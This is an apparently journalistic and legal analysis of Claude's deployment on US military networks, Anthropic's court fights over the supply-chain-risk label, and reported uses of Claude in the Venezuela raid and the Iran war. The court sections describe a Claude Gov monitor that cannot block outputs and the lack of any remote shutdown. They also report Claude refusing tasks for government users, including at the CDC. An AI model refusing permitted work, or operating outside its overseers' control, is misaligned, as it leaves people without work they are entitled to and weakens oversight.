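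On 7 December 2026 two advocacy groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch data protection authority to take action against Microsoft. Their complaint, described in i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026), relies on evidence from a whistleblower and concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit relatives. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the evidence and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch servers.

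Permit holders must prove they have returned to the West Bank by sending a selfie with GPS switched on. A technical review cited by the groups found that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, though the groups described this as a capability, not as proven use. Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson said the company took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions, but that, for data protection reasons, it did not monitor customers' workloads.

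In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that keeping intelligence data in foreign data centres could expose cloud companies to lawsuits and lead courts to restrict their services to Israel. It mentioned French and German laws on human rights in supply chains, and a similar law being prepared in the Netherlands. The 2026 complaint instead relies on European privacy law, which gives extra protection to biometric data such as faces. A Dutch regulator could demand information that Microsoft has chosen not to look at. Journalists and campaigners have so far had to get that information from whistleblowers.

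## Late 2024 to early 2026: Claude enters classified networks through Palantir

Anthropic's partnerships and main Pentagon agreement to supply Claude to the US military were public, but the Pentagon's uses of the model were not, and Anthropic says it could not see them either. When journalists asked what the Israeli military was storing on Azure, Microsoft could search its own billing records and emails. Anthropic had much less to search because Claude ran on classified networks that the government and its contractors controlled.

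The fullest public account of what a developer can see in that position comes from two lawsuits Anthropic filed in March 2026. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence procurement on security grounds. In sworn declarations contesting the finding, Anthropic's executives described how Claude reached the military and what the company could do with it afterwards.

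### Partners, clearances and contracts

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, running on Amazon's cloud. This was probably much quicker for Anthropic than building its own classified service, but it meant that Palantir and Amazon ran the service the agencies used.

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had been the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the US government's classified networks and the first to provide custom models for national security customers. The first claim depends on how one counts deployments through partners. Microsoft and Palantir had agreed in August 2024 to offer GPT-4 in classified environments. OpenAI was not the company deploying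 it, but Anthropic also relied on partners.

The Pentagon has used the custom models, called Claude Gov, through partner platforms since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to work with classified material because of their guardrails. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle such material better, the company said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the second lawsuit. Pentagon analysts were therefore using a model that behaved differently from the public one, under different rules.

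The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Some Anthropic staff also received clearances. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a direct two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into more of the department's work. Anthropic still did not run Claude on Pentagon systems. The district court found that its only role there was to provide the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.

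The older, indirect arrangement also remained important. In a March 2026 memorandum, Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He wrote that the use was clearly allowed under Anthropic's existing contract with "our Prime contractor", so the disputed terms were ones Anthropic had agreed with another company.

### The exceptions for government customers

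Anthropic told the appeals court that it had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy. For government work, it added an addendum that loosened some of the rules. By January 2026, the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a policy that permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection, as well as the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic had already allowed.

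Prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in the second lawsuit, gives an example of autonomous warfare in which Claude could identify an object as a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack had been met, and launch the strike, all without a person's involvement.

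The policy seems to have allowed many uses beyond ordinary office work despite those prohibitions. An officer who used Claude to search intercepted messages for possible targets and then personally decided whether to attack would apparently not have broken the rule on autonomous warfare. Claude could therefore be used in a raid or a bombing campaign without breaching Anthropic's terms, even if that use surprised the public.

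According to Anthropic, the Pentagon raised no objection to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov. The Pentagon then expanded its use of Claude under those terms, which it would later call a threat to national security. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two prohibitions.

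### What Anthropic could see

The monitor on Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read. It cannot block a prompt or change an answer, whereas the safeguards on the commercial service can sometimes intervene.

Suppose a Pentagon employee asked Claude Gov to compile profiles of thousands of Americans who had attended protests. The monitor might give the request a very high score, but the score would not affect Claude's response, and nobody at Anthropic would receive an alert. Claude might refuse because it was trained to respect privacy, or it might comply. If a commercial customer sent the same request, a safeguard might intervene, and Anthropic could warn the customer or close the account.

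The scores on Claude Gov presumably stay with whoever runs the system, so the government or its contractors could use them to look for misuse. The court did not say whether anyone uses them this way.

Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot access or operate any classifiers or probes on a deployed model, according to one of the company's declarations. Probes read signals inside a model as it works. Anthropic's staff also cannot log into a Pentagon system to change a running model or turn it off.

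### What Anthropic could change

The Pentagon had worried that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The district court found that a deployed model's weights stay the same however many prompts it answers, and that Anthropic cannot push changes to it over a network as a software company can with an ordinary program.

To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. Anthropic then hands over the new model, and cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security. The Pentagon also evaluates the model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not carry out or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to feedback and requests. The Pentagon decides whether to install the new model, and the old one keeps running until it does.

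Anthropic can therefore affect how the Pentagon's model behaves only before the Pentagon deploys it. It still has some influence over a customer that wants the latest version. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision in April 2026, it noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. If Anthropic withheld those updates, the military could keep using the model it had, but that model would become outdated.

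The government argued that a new model could contain weaknesses that were hard to detect. This is a reasonable concern, because testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model might receive. But it applies to every supplier of large language models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government also offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate.

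### Why the limits were contractual

The district court called the limits on military use purely contractual because Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" them by technical means. If Anthropic heard that a Pentagon unit had broken the rule on mass surveillance, it could complain to the partner that had accepted the policy, or to the Pentagon under any contract Anthropic had with it.

The September ruling by the D.C. Circuit, which upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, gives more weight to the model's training. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. For example, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a set of written principles on subjects such as privacy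 and avoiding harm.

Both courts' descriptions can be right. The district court was describing the usage policy, which Anthropic cannot enforce on a classified network. The appeals court meant the habits that Claude learns in training and keeps wherever it runs. Those habits might lead Claude Gov to refuse some requests that would also break the policy, but they do not enforce it reliably, because the model, like a human reviewer, often cannot tell from a prompt what the answer is for. Anthropic also does not find out when a refusal happens.

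The best-documented refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. It involved the commercial version of Claude, so it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a military operation. The district court found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

Without access to the prompts, Anthropic also had to argue for its two prohibitions without evidence from military use. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic could describe errors that Claude made in the company's own tests, but could not show how often Claude made them in the Pentagon's work or whether officers caught them.

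### How strong the evidence is

Most of this account comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and some comes from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Anthropic stood to gain from showing that it had no access or kill switch, because the Pentagon had said it feared the company might disable or alter Claude during a war.

The government had the opposite interest and could have contradicted the two executives. It controlled the networks, so its administrators should have been able to find out if Anthropic was reading prompts or connecting to Pentagon systems. In the California case, the government produced no evidence of either. It stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in the middle of an operation, and it relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in its own arguments. This supports his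 account better than silence alone would have.

Anthropic's account was also embarrassing for the company. It had presented its usage policy as a tool for managing Claude's risks, and its executives had to swear that the company could not enforce that policy on some of its most sensitive customers. The embarrassment makes the account somewhat more credible, although the admission also helped Anthropic in this lawsuit.

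Still, "undisputed" in a court order means that the other side did not contest a fact. The judge decided the case on written evidence, without a trial. She used Ramasamy's declaration as background on how the technology worked. She said her conclusion on whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk did not depend on the declaration. No independent party is known to have inspected the Pentagon's systems to check what he said.

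The government contested Anthropic's account in the appeals court. Michael submitted a new declaration listing ways he said Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. One of his points concerned "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic replied that any such engineers would get access only from the Pentagon, to do the Pentagon's work under its supervision. The company denied having any access the customer had not granted, but did not deny that its engineers might work on a deployed model.

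The evidence is strongest on whether Anthropic could control Claude remotely, since that was the main question in both lawsuits, and it is also good on prompts. It is much weaker on what people at Anthropic knew about military operations, because neither side needed to prove that to win.

According to the sworn statement, Anthropic lacked "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon was using the model. Anthropic's lawyers went further in the introduction to their brief, writing that the company had "no visibility" at all once Claude was running in classified Pentagon environments, and Axios' *Anthropic* reported this broader claim. The sworn version is more credible because it leaves open the possibility that Anthropic learned about some uses from other people.

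### What people could have told Anthropic

Anthropic's executives had a general idea of how the Pentagon was using Claude. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among its uses at the Pentagon and other national security agencies. Anthropic also told the appeals court that the Pentagon had embedded its models in its operations and was using them more and more. The company must have learned this from customers, partners, contracts or bills, which show what kinds of work Claude was doing but not whether it had a part in a particular mission.

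Support requests can be more specific, because a customer who complains about a refusal has to say something about the task. Anthropic did hear about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had come up in the emails between Amodei and Michael by early 2026. The Pentagon could report problems with Claude Gov in much the same way, and its feedback on new models might have shown which tasks it had in mind.

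The court record contains few signs that this channel carried much information about operations. Ramasamy said that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback about Claude's performance, and satisfied customers have little reason to describe their work. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation, but there could have been cases that nobody reported.

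Cleared employees could have learned far more. An engineer whom the Pentagon allowed to work on a deployed model might see what officers were asking it to do, but secrecy rules would normally prevent the engineer from telling colleagues who lacked the right clearance or had no need to know. Microsoft may have had the same problem with its staff in Israel. Some Anthropic employees could therefore have known about an operation while the managers responsible for the company's usage policy did not. Neither side's account in court shows whether any Anthropic engineer was in that position.

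Executives also spoke directly with the Pentagon. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language between December 2025 and March 2026, and Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these discussions were mainly about which uses the contract should allow.

Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Anthropic denied ever asking for an approval role in the Pentagon's decisions, and the court found no evidence that it had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policy. The arrangement Michael described would have given Anthropic much more information, because it would have learned of a planned use in advance from each call. Officers would also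 have had to discuss secret operations with a supplier, which helps to explain why the Pentagon found the idea alarming.

Anthropic could also ask its partners, as one of its executives did about the Venezuela raid. Before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Amodei told Pentagon officials that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid, so Anthropic's leadership knew by then of at least one specific military use.

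## January to December 2026: the Venezuela raid, a question to Palantir and the court cases

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. No Americans died in the raid, but Venezuela and Cuba both said they had lost dozens of soldiers and security personnel. In mid-February journalists reported that the US military had used Claude during the operation. Anthropic had not announced this and would not confirm it.

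An unnamed official then alleged that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was involved. By early March the Pentagon was citing such a question as one of its reasons for declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September, under a different statute.

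### What the sources said about the raid

Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two people with knowledge of the situation who said the military used Claude during the active operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so Claude may have done similar work in January. It was also unclear whether the military used any other company's model in the raid.

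At first, the reporters could not tell whether this use of Claude had gone through Palantir. In another article that month, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, they wrote that it had. This is plausible, since the US military used Claude mainly through Palantir's software.

Using Claude "during the operation" could mean very different things. An analyst in the United States might have asked it to summarise intercepted radio traffic while troops were still on the ground, and a commander might have acted on the summary within minutes. Or a staff officer might have used it to edit a progress report for Washington. Nobody has disclosed the prompts, the outputs or which unit used it. Axios did not report any claim by its sources that Claude had picked targets or controlled weapons.

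Later legal papers made the claim that US forces used Claude more credible. In his memorandum of 2 March, Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had questioned "the use of their technology in our warfighting systems". In September the majority of the D.C. Circuit referred to a dispute over Claude's use in "an ongoing overseas military operation". Neither passage names Venezuela. The memorandum fits the raid, but "ongoing" is an odd description of an operation that ended with Maduro's capture, and the judges may have meant something broader. The claim therefore no longer rests only on anonymous sources, but what the model contributed is as unclear as it was in February.

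Anthropic's spokesperson would not discuss any specific operation and said that every use of Claude had to comply with the company's usage policies. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied in all cases. The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts, so its confidence must have come from what partners and officials told it, or from how much the policy allowed.

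### The question to Palantir

The senior administration official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the question implied possible disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". Anthropic's spokesperson denied this, saying the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

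Michael gave the government's version twice, in the March memorandum and then in a declaration for the California lawsuit. The published accounts compare as follows.

| Who | When | Account | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior administration official | Mid-February | An Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid, and seemed to disapprove | Anonymous statement to Axios |
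| Anthropic's spokesperson | Mid-February | Anthropic had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had only routine technical discussions with partners | Public statement for the company |
| Michael | 2 March | Anthropic's leadership questioned a use that its contract with the Pentagon's main contractor clearly permitted | Internal government memorandum |
| Michael | 17 March | An unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the propriety of the use in a comment to a supplier of operational software | Sworn declaration |
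| Anthropic, on what Amodei had said | Before 27 February | Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use | Sworn declaration, which the government did not dispute |

Anthropic's denial is narrower than it sounds. The spokesperson did not rule out that someone had contacted Palantir, and a question about whether Claude had been running in a particular system might count as a technical matter. The official claimed only that the executive's question hinted at an objection. The spokesperson and the official could be describing the same conversation and disagreeing about its tone. Nothing published suggests that the official or Michael heard it. Someone at Palantir presumably told the Pentagon, since Anthropic had little reason to.

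Michael made a more modest claim under oath. In the memorandum he blamed "Anthropic leadership" and placed the questioning during active military operations, but in the declaration he described a comment by one executive to a vendor. If this was the question about Venezuela, the timing was also less alarming than the memorandum suggests. The official described someone asking whether the military *had used* Claude, and a question asked after the raid could not have endangered the troops who carried it out.

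A company that had agreed limits with its customers, but had no logs to show whether they were kept, might naturally ask its partner what had happened. The executive may also have disapproved. The raid had killed people, and a source told Axios that some of Anthropic's engineers were uneasy about working with the Pentagon. Amodei's assurance establishes the company's position but is weaker evidence of the executive's motive, particularly if Amodei gave it after the complaint had reached the press.

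Amodei may well have given the assurance at his meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took it from the declaration that describes that meeting. If he did, the spokesperson was right in mid-February to say that Anthropic had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon.

### How the question became a reason for the designation

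Anthropic and the Pentagon were already at odds over two prohibitions the company wanted to keep. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On 9 January, six days after the raid, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. The official who spoke to Axios said it was unclear exactly what the two prohibitions covered. The official also said the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or accept Claude unexpectedly blocking some of them.

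The alleged question gave the Pentagon an example. Until then the fear that Anthropic might second-guess a mission seems to have been hypothetical.

At the 24 February meeting Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude, according to the company's undisputed account. But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers, which would never hold a veto over it. He did not describe the model as unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

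The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced, also on social media, that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation, and forbade its contractors, suppliers and partners to do any business with Anthropic. The military went on using Claude in the Iran war.

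The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. Michael described a risk that had grown in stages. By his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms that constrained the Pentagon more than the law did, then claimed a role in approving operations, and later used the negotiations for publicity and became hostile in the press. Finally, he wrote, its "hostile posture was even further compounded" when its leadership questioned the use of its technology.

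The question to Palantir was the only event in that passage connected with an actual operation. This made it valuable to Michael's case, because he warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. Without the question, he had only contract talks and press coverage to support the warning.

The Pentagon's conduct that week suggests that it feared Anthropic less than Michael's language implied. On the morning of 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael sent Amodei revised contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests this, since using the Act would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

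The government later gave the court another reason for its distrust, an internal message in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement "safety theater". But the news article that disclosed the message came out on 4 March, too late to have influenced the determination.

The designation also affected Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about it. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

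### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Hegseth relied on two laws. One is section 3252, a military procurement statute that Congress enacted out of concern that global supply chains left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The other is section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic filed both there and in California on 9 March.

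Both laws allow the government to exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently.

| | Military procurement statute | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
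| The purpose or effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" the product or its information |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful |

The 2018 act's broader wording helped the Pentagon because "any person" describes an American company much more easily than "an adversary" does, and because a supplier might manipulate a product without trying to damage it.

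Early court decisions went in opposite directions. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under the military statute, along with the two orders announced on social media, but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, so the Pentagon could continue to exclude Anthropic. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

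### The California judgment

In her final judgment, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had broken the military procurement statute and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process. She found that once the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into deployed models, its only remaining reason specific to the company was "trust". She concluded that the government's distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism.

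She found little in the record about the executive's question to Palantir, which might have reflected doubts that Claude could do the job, moral or legal concerns, or something else. Michael had not identified any step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and nobody disputed Amodei's assurance that the company had no objection. On those facts, the question could hardly show that Anthropic intended sabotage.

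For the free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the criticism. Government lawyers argued that officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin did not accept this. The company's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials gave it high-level clearances and praised its work. The government had also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, so accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

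Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The statute also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the record did not show which alternatives he had considered. The statute did not allow him to forbid defence contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic.

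Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute who had supported the government in the appeals court, agreed that officials could not end judicial review by invoking national security. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objected that the judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a better argument than the memorandum's warning about backdoors because it does not assume that Anthropic has remote access or hostile intentions. A commander might reasonably worry that a model would refuse an order in an emergency, whatever its maker intended.

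### The appeals court ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted a version of that argument. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 act. The majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions and past refusals, and on the dispute over the overseas operation.

Remote access mattered much less on this view, because a model keeps its trained refusals wherever it runs. Lin thought Anthropic's lack of access removed the basis for the Pentagon's fears, but the majority's stated grounds did not depend on access. The majority also quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure, but a military customer could equally take it to mean that the software has views of its own.

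At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had focused on the unpredictability of AI models. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can predict all their answers. If these features were enough for an exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any frontier developer. Anthropic differed in its refusal to accept all lawful uses, which by itself looks more like a reason to choose another supplier than evidence of manipulation.

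*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, similarly warned of greater uncertainty for contractors. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), the legal writer Kevin Frazier criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that the record of Congress's deliberations pointed to different threats from the one the judges found.

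The majority and Lin also described the disputed use of Claude differently. According to the majority, the parties had disagreed over whether Anthropic's contract prohibited the use, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". In the California record, Michael wrote that the use was clearly permitted, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object. If both courts meant the same incident, the two sides agreed about the contract before the designation.

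The judges in Washington may have relied on other evidence, since Michael gave them a further declaration. A past question could still have left officials worried about the next operation. But their uncertainty would have been about what Anthropic might do in future, and the company had already said it would not obstruct this use. A developer that cannot see prompts may have to ask its partners how a customer is using its model. After this ruling, it would have to consider whether the customer might treat such a question as a sign of unreliability.

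Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the act's definition of a risk. This is hard to reconcile with her remarks at the May hearing, where she called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, Bloomberg Government reported. The summary may have left out a "not".

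### Where the rulings conflict

A company might be a risk under the 2018 act and not under the military statute because the definitions differ. That difference does not explain the courts' disagreement about free speech, because the First Amendment is the same in both cases. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. The D.C. Circuit majority found that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term they considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI.

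Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority. He threatened the designation unless Anthropic accepted all lawful uses, and as far as the record shows he did not ask the company to stop speaking in public. Lin had contrary evidence in the announcements, where Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. She also noted that nobody in the government had raised a possible supply-chain risk until the dispute was in the news.

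The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was judging the public announcements as well as the formal designation, and the sweeping ban on business with Anthropic looked much more like punishment than procurement. The appeals court was reviewing an exclusion under the 2018 act, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts and subcontracts for its work. A practical purpose is easier to see in that narrower measure. Still, the same officials had made both decisions within a few days, largely for the same stated reasons.

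The courts also disagreed about notice. The 2018 act normally requires an agency to warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it, but lets the agency act first in urgent national security cases. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Lin found that the government had not shown an urgent need to act before Anthropic could respond. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that one of the documents dated 3 March did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

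Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can no longer rely on Hegseth's announcement to stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

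The legal writer Samuel Morse expected the court to agree to a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), he cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and courts are often reluctant to overrule a defence secretary in wartime. The rehearing request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the appeals ruling remained in force.

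## March to December 2026: Claude in the Iran war

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel started bombing Iran the next day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude.

The public already knew that Claude was on military networks. The new reports were about its role in a large bombing campaign, including whether it had any part in a strike that destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab on the campaign's first day.

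### What the sources say Claude did

Maven combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data, and commanders can plan strikes in it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven.

On 4 March, The Washington Post reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to two people (quoted in Reece, 2026). The newspaper described the same functions a week later in a story that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). This time it credited the work to Maven and wrote that Claude powered the US version "in part". Its sources were anonymous people familiar with the system. Neither passage makes clear which part of the software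 produced the targets, coordinates and rankings.

Other reporters described a smaller role for Claude. The New York Times (2026) wrote on 11 March that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Scientific American described it as summarising information for the Pentagon. A Pentagon logistics programmer had told a local news site that the department had integrated "a Claude-based system" into many core operational decisions, but Defense One (2026) disputed this, explaining that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. A logistics programmer may know how widely the department uses a tool but not how Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, chooses targets.

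Some later accounts went further than the original reporting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* stated that Claude had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post's sources had said that Maven suggested hundreds, and the 1,000 figure was the number of targets US forces struck.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because one request can involve both summarising and ranking. An officer might, for example, ask Claude to summarise the ten most important sites around a port from a list analysts had already compiled. Claude would not have created any targets, but its answer would affect which sites the officer looked at first. Nobody has published a prompt or answer from the war that would show whether officers used Claude this way.

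The military may also have used Claude outside Maven. Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that two people familiar with the technology confirmed the military was using Anthropic's products in the war. The article adds that, separately from the Palantir partnership, the Pentagon used them to analyse imagery and other intelligence under its $200 million pilot programme.

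### What officials confirmed

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 11 March that US forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds. He said people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He did not name Claude or say what the tools recommended.

Six days later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, told reporters that the Pentagon had moved all its Maven work off Anthropic's models "months ago". He also said the department had made a mistake by relying on a single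 model.

Together, these statements put Claude's use in the war on the record, and the evidence for its place in Maven no longer depends on anonymous sources. They do not confirm that Claude proposed or ranked targets.

Cooper's assurance about human decisions is credible as a description of procedure. A former senior defence official told the Post that lawyers review proposed targets and a three-star commander usually approves them, whether or not AI generated them. But the assurance does not cover how long anyone spent on each target. Three people familiar with the vetting process also said that older targets in Iran may not have had an up-to-date check.

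### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in southern Iran while parents were on their way to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 dead. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

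The school stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances. The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and had relied on outdated target coding from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to press reports that Just Security summarises. The agency maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an office responsible for keeping it current.

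Later reports explained why nobody corrected the entry. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but colleagues missed the note because the military's systems were not connected, The Decoder reported, citing the Los Angeles Times. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence in order to move faster, even though the target-development platform contained alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

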